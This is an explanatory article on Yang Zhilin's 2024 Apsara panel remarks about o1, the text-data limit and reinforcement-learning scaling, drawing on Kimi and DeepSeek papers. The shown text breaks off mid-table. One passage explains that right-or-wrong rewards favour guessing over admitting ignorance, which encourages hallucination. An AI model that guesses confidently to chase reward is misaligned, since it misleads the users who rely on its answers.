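# Yang Zhilin at the 2024 Apsara Conference on OpenAI's o1 and a new scaling paradigm

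## The panel, its background and how it was reported

On 19 September 2024 Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined a panel discussion at the Apsara Conference (Yunqi in Chinese), Alibaba Cloud's annual technology fair in Hangzhou. A week earlier OpenAI had released o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Yang said o1 raised the upper limit of what AI could do. Developers had worried that good text for training models was running out, and he took o1 as a sign that they could keep improving models by putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

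Yang shared the stage with Jiang Daxin, founder of the model developer StepFun, and Zhu Jun, chief scientist of Shengshu, which makes video-generation models. Zhang Peng, who founded the technology publication GeekPark and its channel for entrepreneurs, Founder Park, asked the questions. He is not the Zhang Peng who heads the model developer Zhipu.

Founder Park published a Chinese transcript on 19 September. NetEase's *o1发布后，信息量最大的圆桌对话* (2026), whose headline translates as "The most informative round table since o1's release", is a later copy. Two remarks are consistent with the date. In the Chinese transcript, Jiang mentions that o1 came out "last week". In Geopolitechs' English translation, *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*, Zhang refers to an earlier speech by "Mr. Wu", Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu, who spoke on the conference's opening day.

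The conversation went well beyond o1. Zhang asked about the previous 18 months of AI and the next 18, the computing power and data that reinforcement learning would need, and how to build products. He also asked Yang which numbers he would look at if he were an investor. Yang answered that daily users and retention mattered, but that he would first ask whether a product offered something ChatGPT did not, and whether its market would grow or shrink as models improved.

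### Yang and Moonshot in 2024

Yang was 31 at the time. He grew up in Shantou, in Guangdong province, and according to Caixin Global (2026) he nearly studied humanities before his high school picked him for its informatics-olympiad programme. That led to Tsinghua University, where he began in thermodynamics. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, according to a Fortune profile (2026).

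He researched language models, and ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* credits him as first author of two much-cited papers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL is directly relevant to his company's later work. Standard language models of that period read text in separate blocks of fixed length and could not use anything outside the current block. Transformer-XL kept the model's internal results from the previous block and used them in processing the next one. This lengthened the context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

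Moonshot also made long context its commercial bet. Yang founded the company in 2023, and by September 2024 its chatbot, Kimi, accepted inputs of up to two million Chinese characters, according to Tech Edition's *Chinese AI founder praises major breakthrough in OpenAI's latest model*. Yang valued long context for more than the convenience of uploading long documents. In an interview published by the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn in February 2024, he argued that a model able to hold a user's whole history in its context would not need to be retrained separately for that user.

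Kimi had many users by then. *Kimi Garners 36 Million MAUs* (Sun, 2024) reports more than 36 million monthly users in October 2024. Sun dates the chatbot's launch to 16 November 2023, while Tech Edition dates it to October 2023. Alibaba was an early investor in Moonshot. Tencent invested later, raising the company's valuation from 3 billion to 3.3 billion US dollars, the highest among the new Chinese model companies.

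### What OpenAI had announced

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Post-training is everything that follows, including training the model to imitate good answers and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives rewards based on the results, and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded. "Scaling" means improving a model by using more computing power on it, and until 2024 that had mostly meant larger pretraining runs.

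A chain of thought is the intermediate text in which a model works towards its answer. OpenAI used large-scale RL to make o1's chains of thought productive, and one of its published samples shows the model solving a cipher. The model receives a line of scrambled letters with its solution, "Think step by step", and must decode a second line. It finds that every scrambled word is exactly twice as long as its solution, so two letters must stand for one. After trying several rules that fail, it averages the two letters' places in the alphabet. The first pair is *o*, the 15th letter, and *y*, the 25th, which average to 20, the place of *T*, the first letter of "Think". Near the end, the model miscounts the last word as 22 letters long and cannot make the pairs match that count. It then numbers the letters one by one, finds 20, and finishes decoding. The message is about the number of R's in "strawberry",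 a joke on o1's nickname before its release.

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released two versions, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Its most quoted result came from the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem examination for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools. Coinlive, in a Chinese summary of the announcement, gives these averages:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 score |
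|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model | 12% |
| o1, one attempt per problem | 74% |
| o1, most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

Wenxuecity (2024) noted two days after the launch that o1 had reached the 89th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces. Later models have far surpassed these scores. More important for the panel, OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more RL during training and with more time to think when in use. Inference compute, the computing power a model consumes in use, had played a small part in discussions of scaling until then.

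Some Chinese commentators were less excited. The Wenxuecity article already described o1 as a paradigm shift from scaling up pretraining to scaling up inference, but added that it worked in a limited range of fields and did little yet for people building applications. In *ChatGPT快两岁了,AI的下一步往何方?*, Yang Wei, a management scholar at the China Europe International Business School, wrote that the public was warier than at earlier OpenAI launches, with people asking why this was not GPT-5 and whether the old approach of adding ever more computing power had reached its limit.

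### "Vertical" and "horizontal" progress

Zhang opened the panel by asking whether AI was slowing down. All three guests said it was speeding up. Jiang pointed to the number of new models and to three releases that had impressed him: GPT-4o (which combined text, images and sound in one model), version 12 of Tesla's driving software, and o1. Zhu said the learning curve was getting steeper because researchers now knew the route and had the computing infrastructure to follow it.

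Yang described progress along two dimensions. The vertical one was intelligence, which he measured by how well text models could perform. The horizontal one was the spread to other modalities, such as images, video and sound, which gave models more skills and let them take on more kinds of tasks.

Most of his examples were vertical. He said that models had failed mathematics contests outright a year earlier and now scored above 90. In programming they could beat many professional contestants, and tools like Cursor, an editor that writes code from instructions in ordinary language, were spreading as a result. Context length had also grown. Most models in 2023 could take in 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but by the time of the panel 128,000 was standard, and some models accepted a million or even ten million. Yang, who headed a long-context company, called this an important foundation for rising intelligence.

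His examples of the horizontal dimension were OpenAI's video generator Sora and new products that turned a research paper into a podcast conversation between two convincing voices.

The mathematics claim is a little generous if he meant o1. He named neither the contest nor the model, but on the AIME o1 scored above 90% only when it could make a thousand attempts at each problem and a scoring function picked the best. With one attempt it scored 74%, still six times GPT-4o's result, so the direction he described was right even if his figure was somewhat high. His point about programming agrees well with the Codeforces percentile.

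Yang also observed in this answer that much recent progress had come from better algorithms and data in post-training rather than from scaling, a point that set up his remarks on o1. Post-training runs in shorter cycles than pretraining, and he thought this was one reason progress had accelerated.

### Two transcripts

Yang's remarks are available only in two edited texts. Founder Park describes its Chinese version as a tidied record of the live event. Geopolitechs' English version runs from the moderator's greeting to his closing thanks and contains no discussion of alignment, misuse or loss of control.

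The Chinese and English texts are different edits of the same event. The English text includes a greeting, a mention of Wu's speech, and a compliment in which Zhu calls Yang one of the earliest pioneers of language models. The Chinese text has none of these, but it includes a list of rival models, recited by Jiang, that the English lacks. Geopolitechs therefore probably worked from another record of the panel, and a phrase that occurs only in the English may be something a speaker said and Founder Park cut. Other differences look like mistakes.

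| Passage | Chinese text (NetEase) | English text (Geopolitechs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Models failed contests completely last year and now score above 90 | AI "struggled in tasks like generating images or competing in math contests" and now scores over 90% |
| Programming | Models beat many professional contestants | AI outperforms "many professional programmers" |
| Recent gains | Many come from better post-training algorithms and data | The same, plus a sentence crediting breakthroughs in mathematics to "advancements in technology" |

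The second row matters most. Beating people in timed contests is a narrower achievement than outperforming them at their profession, and an English reader would think Yang had claimed the broader one. The first row makes the comparison less sharp, because a score above 90 is meaningless for image generation.

The English text has other careless errors that are noticeable without knowing Chinese. Its title refers to five founders, but the text introduces only four people, including the moderator. It calls the new model "GPT-o1". Jiang seems to say that OpenAI had used tens of thousands of chips to train a "strawberry-picking model", which must be a garbled reference to o1's nickname.

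The English translation of the passage on o1 is reliable enough for the gist, but less so for individual phrases. Founder Park's subheading for that part of the discussion translates as "o1 raised AI's upper limit and brought a new paradigm", and its first half agrees closely with the opening of Yang's answer in English. But within a few sentences the translation has Yang speak of a tenfold boost to GDP and then of tenfold gains in productivity, which are different quantities, so it would be unwise to rely on either phrase.

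The "new paradigm" in the subheading has become the panel's slogan, but it came from Jiang and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before it was associated with Yang. In the English text, Jiang, who spoke first, used the phrase "new scaling paradigm". Zhang later told Yang that Altman had called o1 a paradigm shift and asked whether he agreed. Yang replied that o1 was significant and explained why, without using the word "paradigm". He plainly accepted the idea, and the translation is so loose that the missing word proves little.

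### Who published it, and with what interest

Founder Park presented the panel favourably. Its one-line summary is that AI is developing fast and still accelerating, and the first subheading makes much the same point. The moderator's own publication produced the record of the event, chose its emphases and wrote the headline praising it. GeekPark posted the copy on NetEase, a large Chinese news portal, on 28 September 2026. Twenty-one minutes earlier it had posted another old conversation of Zhang's, NetEase's *张鹏对谈汪华、袁进辉、胡修涵* (2026), about surviving as a start-up in 2025. The o1 panel's reappearance after two years looks like an archive upload rather than a fresh judgement on what the speakers had said.

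The host, Alibaba Cloud, also had a stake, because it sells computing power and the panellists agreed that o1 would make customers need much more of it. Its parent company had invested in Moonshot. Yang told Zhang that Moonshot had already made some investments in the area, and products soon followed. Jiang, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*, reported on a version of Kimi that the company advertised as able to "think and reflect". On 16 November 2024 Moonshot launched K0-math, a model for mathematical reasoning. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* records Yang's admission that the model handled hard problems but sometimes stumbled over easy ones. Yang presumably believed in the approach, since he was spending scarce money on it. But he was about to enter the same market as a competitor, and nobody on the stage had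 a reason to argue the other side.

### The Tianjin remarks and the English reports

Yang had already discussed o1 in public before the panel, at a session in Tianjin on 14 September, two days after the model's release. Tech Edition reports that he called o1 an "important improvement" and linked it to a shortage of natural training data, as he would again in Hangzhou. He noted that o1 often spent 20 seconds or more on a hard question, and he expected later models to handle tasks that take a person hours.

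English-language coverage tends to mix up the Apsara panel and the Tianjin event. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI's latest LLM opens doors for China's AI startups* reports on the Apsara panel and conveys Yang's main point, that o1 raises the ceiling of AI and opens opportunities for start-ups. It also quotes him as saying that engineers use RL to generate new data because they have exhausted the "organic" kind, which closely resembles Tech Edition's account of Tianjin. In the translated transcript of the panel, Jiang, not Yang, explains how a model can produce its own training data.

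The same article links Jiang's complaint about the cost of computing to American restrictions on chip exports. In the translated transcript, Jiang talks only about cost and scale, though he may well have had the restrictions in mind. The article also misnames Yang as "Kunal Zhilin".

Later articles repeated the mistake. ForgeIQ's *China's AI Startups Gear Up as OpenAI's New LLM Sparks Innovation* uses the same wrong name and turns the Digital Insider's paraphrase into a direct quotation about an approach that "could completely reshape industries". The translated transcript contains no such sentence. AIChief's *OpenAI's New Model Ignites Ambitions of China's AI Innovators* also repeats the name. It is dated November 2025, fourteen months after the event, but presents o1 as a recent launch.

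## The data limit and the question of what to scale next

When Zhang asked whether o1 was a paradigm shift, Yang replied with an argument. Geopolitechs' translation gives its steps slightly out of order, but in sequence they are:

1. In the 70 or 80 years of AI's history, scaling is the only approach that has worked consistently.
2. Developers have largely used up the best text on the internet, and adding more brings diminishing returns.
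3. RL combined with a language model would give computing power a new use, provided that the model kept improving as the computing power grew.
4. o1 shows that this is at least feasible.
5. The ceiling on what AI can do has therefore risen.

Yang qualified the claim about o1, saying that its improvements were less linear and less certain than GPT-4's, which had scaled predictably. In pretraining, a developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their results and estimate how well a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. Yang did not think RL was that predictable yet. He gave no figures on the panel for the data shortage that people had worried about.

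### The data limit in numbers

The curve that developers fit is a scaling law, an equation found by experiment. It relates a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, to the amount of computing power, the amount of text and the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Each further cut in loss takes several times the resources of the one before. Diminishing returns are therefore normal in pretraining and do not by themselves show that it has reached a limit. A shortage of text is a different problem because it would stop developers from moving any further along the curve.

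*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated when that might happen; the figures here come from the 2024 revision. The estimate starts from a common rule for using training compute well, which is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens needs total computing power *C* = 6*ND*. Substituting *N* = *D*/20 gives *D* = √(20*C*/6), so the text needed grows with the square root of the computing power. A developer with 100 times the computing power needs 10 times the text to train a model with 10 times the parameters.

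| Training compute | Text needed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (roughly GPT-4) | 13 trillion tokens | 0.65 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 130 trillion tokens | 6.5 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 410 trillion tokens | 20 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply by multiplying the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page. Their median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They then lowered the estimate because only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text seemed good enough to train on. They also raised it because developers can train on the good text several times, which they considered equivalent to having three to five times as much text. These adjustments nearly cancel out and leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, which is what a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use.

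The largest datasets in 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while the supply of text was growing by 10% a year at most. If those trends continue, a single training run would use the whole supply in about 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032.

Private posts and messages might raise the total supply of text to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would delay the data limit by only a year and a half, and training on them would seriously breach privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

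By these estimates, the worry Yang described looks premature. Meta's Llama 3, one of the largest disclosed training runs when he spoke, used 15 trillion tokens, less than 4% of the effective stock. Two months after the panel, Yang gave a much lower figure for the supply. KrASIA reported him as saying that 20 years of the internet had produced "tens of terabytes of tokens", where "terabytes" is probably a mistranslation of "trillions".

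Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. Keeping the best 10% to 40% of it and training on it once would provide 13 to 52 trillion tokens. Yang was about right if he meant good text that a developer could easily obtain, but too pessimistic if he meant all the text that could usefully go into training.

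Developers can also need more text than the 20-token rule implies. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 32 billion out of a trillion. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula above. For that much compute, the rule gives only about 3 trillion tokens, or about a fifth of what Moonshot used. The comparison is rough because the rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Training a model with fewer active parameters on more text reduces the compute needed to run it, but developers then reach the data limit sooner.

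### What reinforcement learning needs instead

In RL, the model writes its own attempts, so the scarce inputs that the developer has to supply are problems and a way to check the answers, rather than more text.

On the panel, Jiang described the resulting mix as a small amount of human data and a large amount that the model generates through self-play. The term comes from programs such as AlphaZero, which learned games by playing against themselves, and its use for language models is looser. Jiang thought self-play data could in theory grow without limit, but he said its quality was critical and would depend on the method for generating it and on how capable the base model was.

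Even if RL can generate text "without limit," the amount of text is a poor measure of how much the model learns from it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems and the model makes 1,000 attempts at each, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. That produces 100 billion tokens. But if the developer only marks each final answer right or wrong, the model receives just 10 million marks, each carrying at most one bit of information. Human text provides much more information per token, because the model can compare its prediction with the real next token at every position.

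Checking makes the generated text useful. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence on training with model-written text. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can become more uniform and less realistic, but the approach had worked well where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics, programming and games. Yang made a similar point in November 2024, when he called data the core issue for RL. Since the model produces all of this data, it needs feedback on whether a line of thought is right. He was optimistic that this would take little human work, and said that labelling 100 examples could make a big difference, with the model doing the rest.

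The supply of checkable problems may also be limited. At AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing in January 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that tasks with verifiable results were gradually running out. A program can test whether code runs, but people still have to judge whether a web page looks good. If Tang is right, RL has replaced a shortage of text with a shortage of problems and graders. That is still an improvement, because writing new problems costs developers far less than commissioning as much new text as the internet contains. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives an abridged translation of the summit, and Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) gives a fuller machine translation.

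### Whether only scaling has worked

Taken literally, Yang's claim about AI's history is wrong, and he gave a good counterexample himself. In his talk at AGI-Next, he compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. The two predict equally well over the first hundred tokens of a passage, but the Transformer does much better after that. That advantage came from a better design, and an LSTM developer could not have matched it with a somewhat larger budget.

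Algorithms have also improved steadily since the Transformer. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about 2.5-fold each year, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3-fold to 6-fold. More recently, Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the training compute, at a cost of around half a million dollars. Magic compared the models by how well they predicted unseen code, research papers and mathematical reasoning.

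A weaker version of the claim holds up much better. Yang said in November 2024 that all good algorithms work well with scaling. This fits the history, in which the methods that lasted were those that kept improving as people gave them more computing power. Magic followed the same logic. After making training cheaper, it ran its recipe with ten times the computing power, for about $4 million, and overtook every public open base model on its prediction tests.

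But the weaker version supports less of Yang's argument. It implies that RL would have to scale to matter, not that the field most needed more computing power in 2024. In November of that year, Yang himself said that developers had to change their algorithms.

### Pretraining after 2024

By late 2024 many people thought that pretraining had stalled. The think tank CFG replied to them in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, which reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. Leaks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggested the same. CFG argued that pretraining was only one part of building a model, so a plateau there did not mean a plateau in AI.

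At the launch of K0-math, Yang said that scaling still held but that what developers scaled had changed. From the invention of the Transformer up to GPT-4, they had suitable algorithms and enough data, and their main problem was adding computing power. Now, he said, more computing power would not directly help, because good text was scarce. When an interviewer asked whether a different architecture might solve this, Yang said no, because developers needed a better learning algorithm or a better goal for the model to learn from.

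He still expected pretraining to yield another half to one full generation of models, with leading developers taking it to an extreme in 2025. He had also become more confident in RL. In September he had considered o1's gains less certain than GPT-4's, but by November he called RL "highly deterministic", presumably meaning a safe bet, and said the main difficulty was tuning the model properly.

Moonshot had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Yang doubted that anybody could keep raising pretraining budgets from $1 billion to $10 billion and then $100 billion in successive years. Post-training also needed scaling, but it started from a lower base, so he expected ideas to matter more than computing power for a long time. He thought this favoured companies like his own.

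There was more to gain from pretraining than Yang expected, and some of the best evidence comes from his own company. After releasing K2 in 2025, Moonshot trained the model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text, according to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times K2's total. Within days Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn's explainer on K3's pretraining, *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*.

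The published sizes of training datasets do not show a general shortage of text either. The trend that Villalobos and colleagues projected would put the largest datasets at about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and nearly 60 trillion in 2026. Alibaba exceeded the first figure by training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, twice as many as it had used for Qwen2.5 the year before. Other developers stayed close to Llama 3's 15 trillion. K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion, and *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model from August 2026, gives 12.5 trillion, which would be more than 15 trillion if the text were divided into tokens the way other models do it. These developers may have found good text scarce, or they may have lacked the computing power to use more. Moonshot did not disclose the total for K3, and several of the largest companies publish no figures.

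Pretraining also improved because developers made better use of what they already had. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot says changes to K3's architecture, training methods and data recipes made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, measured by how much the model improves for a given amount of computing power.

### Learning more from each token

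Yang made this approach the centre of his AGI-Next keynote. He repeated that the internet's data was finite and that good data was growing more slowly than models were improving. This time he proposed "token efficiency", meaning reaching the same loss with fewer training tokens. Token efficiency determines how good a model a developer can build when the supply of text is fixed, rather than only saving money as it does when text is plentiful.

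His main example was the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. Most developers had used one called Adam since 2014. Moonshot switched to a newer one, Muon, and reached the same loss with half the data. At larger scale, Muon made the scores that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to grow explosively, which can ruin a training run. Moonshot added a correction, QK-clip, that scales down the weights used to compute those scores when the scores pass a threshold. With this correction, the company trained K2 on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss.

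Doubling token efficiency helps but does not remove the data limit. Under the square-root rule, a fourfold increase in computing power requires twice as much text. If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, a doubling covers nine or ten months of growth. Developers would have to find another such improvement nearly every year, which is roughly what Yang was proposing. He told the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026 that scaling had never meant simply adding energy or computing power by brute force (Li, 2026, *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟*).

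The keynote also clarified whether Yang thought RL would replace pretraining or depend on it, which his o1 answer had left open. He described an agent's RL training as a search. A model asked to write an operating system cannot try every possible sequence of tokens, almost all of which are nonsense. It uses what it learned in pretraining to choose which attempts are worth making, so a better pretrained model has less to search through. Yang acknowledged that researchers might one day reach general intelligence with little or no such prior knowledge, but he expected them to get there sooner by using it.

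Cursor, which makes the code editor Yang praised on the panel, has tested this relation directly. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took Moonshot's K2.5, continued its pretraining on a large body of mostly code, and then applied RL. To test whether the extra pretraining helped, the team gave a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family three different amounts of it, then trained each version with RL. The versions that predicted code better before RL also performed better after it. This is what one would expect from Yang's account, though the evidence comes from one small model in one field.

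Jiang had raised the same possibility on the o1 panel. Many developers believed at the time that enlarging models beyond about a trillion parameters brought too little benefit for the cost. Jiang said that if RL amplified a larger base model's abilities, the extra parameters might be worth the cost, and demand for computing power would rise with both model size and data. He said this still had to be verified. Moonshot's decision to nearly triple K2's size, after a year and a half of heavy investment in RL, suggests that at least one of the companies represented on the panel came to believe it.

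## Whether reinforcement learning scales and generalises

Yang told the panel that the key issue was whether RL would keep improving models as developers put more computing power into it. Zhang then asked about generalisation, which is when a model applies skills learned in training to different tasks. o1 was excellent at certain tasks, and he wanted to know whether there was a clear path to excelling at the rest.

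Zhu thought generalisation was still unsolved, according to Geopolitechs' translation. One obstacle was defining the reward. A theorem or a program has a definite standard of success, but people disagree about what counts as good driving or good creative writing. The other was process supervision, which gives the model feedback on each step of its reasoning and would need experts to label those steps. Zhu still hoped that better simulators would let researchers enter new fields faster than they had after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Yang agreed that generalisation was unsolved. He added that developers now had to scale training and inference at the same time, that they had not worked out process supervision, and that models still hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as fact.

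Jiang was more enthusiastic. He borrowed the psychological terms System 1, for fast, instinctive thinking, and System 2, for slow, deliberate thinking. He said GPT-4 could split a problem into steps but followed one path through them, whereas o1 could explore several paths, notice its mistakes and try again. He also said that earlier RL systems had each mastered a single task, and he thought o1 was a big step towards RL for general use. "System 2" fairly describes what o1 writes, as in OpenAI's cipher example, but it doesn't explain much about how o1 works. o1 still produces one token after another, and RL changed which sequences it was likely to produce.

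### How a model learns from right and wrong answers

Suppose a developer gives the model a competition problem with a known answer.

1. The model writes eight attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known one. Two are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.
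3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25. Each correct attempt now has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts likelier and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the weights.
5. The model moves on to other problems and repeats the process, usually for thousands of rounds.

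Subtracting the average makes rare successes count for more. If only one attempt in eight had been correct, its weight would have been +0.875, compared with +0.125 for each correct attempt if seven had been correct. When all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model.

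This is an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final result. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight. If the model makes an error, notices it and recovers, training reinforces the error along with the recovery. Process supervision would give the faulty step a lower score, which is more precise but brings back the labelling cost that worried Zhu.

Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the chains of thought for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. An RL-trained model solved 25 such problems from a school mathematics test, and 23 of them had at least one sound chain of thought. On the harder AIME, four out of six did. A simple right-or-wrong reward also doesn't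 discourage hallucination, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while admitting ignorance gets zero.

### Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1

Two months after its mathematics model, K0-math, Moonshot released a much broader reasoning model and described its training in detail in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). The paper's introduction repeats Yang's argument from the panel almost step by step.

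Moonshot first trained the model to imitate a small set of verified chains of thought that included planning, checking and changing approach. It then used RL with outcome rewards, weighting each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, as in the example above. Another term kept each update from moving the model too far from its previous version. Moonshot also tried training only on the best attempts, without making the wrong ones less likely, but the model learned more slowly.

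Moonshot left out process reward models and tree search, two techniques that many researchers had thought necessary. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In tree search, a program keeps many partial solutions, has a second model score them, and extends the most promising. Moonshot reasoned that the partial solutions and the scores could all be written as text, so a model with enough context could conduct the search inside one long chain of thought. It would try an idea, judge it, and backtrack if necessary, and the length of the context would limit how much it could search. This gave Yang's earlier bet on long context a new use. Moonshot extended the context in RL to 128,000 tokens and reported continued gains on hard problems. To keep a few very long attempts from delaying the rest, it saved unfinished ones and resumed them in the next round.

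Moonshot avoided scoring partial solutions partly because of cost, but also because it hypothesised that such scores could discourage the model from learning to recover from mistakes. Even a perfect scorer would penalise a mistaken step, yet a model that makes the mistake and then recovers has practised finding errors, which it will need to do on harder problems. Moonshot did not test this hypothesis separately.

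Even in mathematics, checking answers took a lot of work. Two correct answers can look different, such as *a*² − 4 and (*a* + 2)(*a* − 2). Moonshot trained one grader to give an immediate verdict and another to reason first. In spot checks, the first was right about 84% of the time and the second about 98.5%, and Moonshot used the second. It excluded proof and multiple-choice questions because a model could too easily pass them with faulty reasoning. Theorem proving therefore has a straightforward reward, as Zhu said, only when something can check the whole proof.

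The published scores put k1.5 roughly level with o1, four months after the panel:

| Test | Kimi k1.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces, percentile | 94 | 94 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| MathVista, mathematics with images | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| MMMU, university questions with images | 70.0% | 77.3% |

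These scores are now dated. By July 2026 a later Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, had scored 96.4% on that year's AIME. But k1.5 settled one of the panel's doubts by showing that a developer could match o1 on checkable problems without process supervision.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published its R1 models in the same month. It went further by applying RL directly to a pretrained model to make R1-Zero, without first showing the model worked chains of thought. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 and the more polished R1 scored 79.8% (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Ring-Zero*). DeepSeek's method, GRPO, also compares each attempt with its group's average, but then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example of eight attempts, the weights become about +1.73 and −0.58. The RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 3.75%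 of the computing power that DeepSeek had used for pretraining. Because DeepSeek got these scores with relatively little RL, the obvious next step was to use far more.

### Fitting a curve to reinforcement learning

On the panel, Yang contrasted o1's uncertain gains with GPT-4's predictable ones. A year later, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL could be made predictable too. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training.

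The results fit an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed after *C* units of computing power, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling the model approaches, *M* is the amount of computing power that brings half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In one set of runs, *B* was about 2 for the best recipe. With that value, the model reaches 90% of its possible gain at three times *M* and 99% at nine times *M*.

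The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, and it closely predicted the second. This is good evidence that RL can be predictable, and it supports Yang's growing confidence in late 2024. But only stable recipes were predictable in this way. Some popular ones broke down in longer runs, and some that looked better at first had lower ceilings. In one recipe, the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities. Reducing this mismatch by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

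The curve is less encouraging about how far RL can go, because the model's performance levels off well short of solving every problem. In pretraining, by contrast, more resources have kept reducing the loss within the range developers have explored. But the RL ceiling applies to one model trained repeatedly on one set of problems, not to RL in general. Longer chains of thought raised the ceiling, and so did a larger model, which overtook the smaller one's final result with a sixth of the RL computing power.

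Tang and colleagues, from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group, extended the size comparison to a trillion parameters. Like DeepSeek with R1-Zero, they started from pretrained models and gave them no worked solutions. After 3,600 steps, the trillion-parameter model scored 89% on AIME 2024 and 83% on AIME 2025. A model with 104 billion parameters scored 72% and 64% after 5,200 steps.

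They describe the larger model as more efficient, which is true per training step. But it uses 63 billion parameters for each token, compared with the smaller model's 7.4 billion, so a step with the same number of tokens takes about 8.5 times as much compute. The more important result is how much the larger model improved, which fits Yang's AGI-Next account of how RL depends on pretraining.

Training was again unstable. In a test on the smaller model, training with the standard method collapsed within about 800 steps because of the same kind of mismatch that Khatri and colleagues had found. A correction to the calculation prevented the collapse. Both studies support Yang's view that tuning is the main difficulty in RL.

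### Whether training adds ability or only reliability

A higher score after RL may mean that a model has learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or that it has become more reliable at problems it could already solve on a lucky attempt. Yue and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Pass@1 is the ordinary average score, while pass@256 indicates how many problems the model can solve at all.

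A made-up example with two problems shows how the measures can move in opposite directions:

| Model | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
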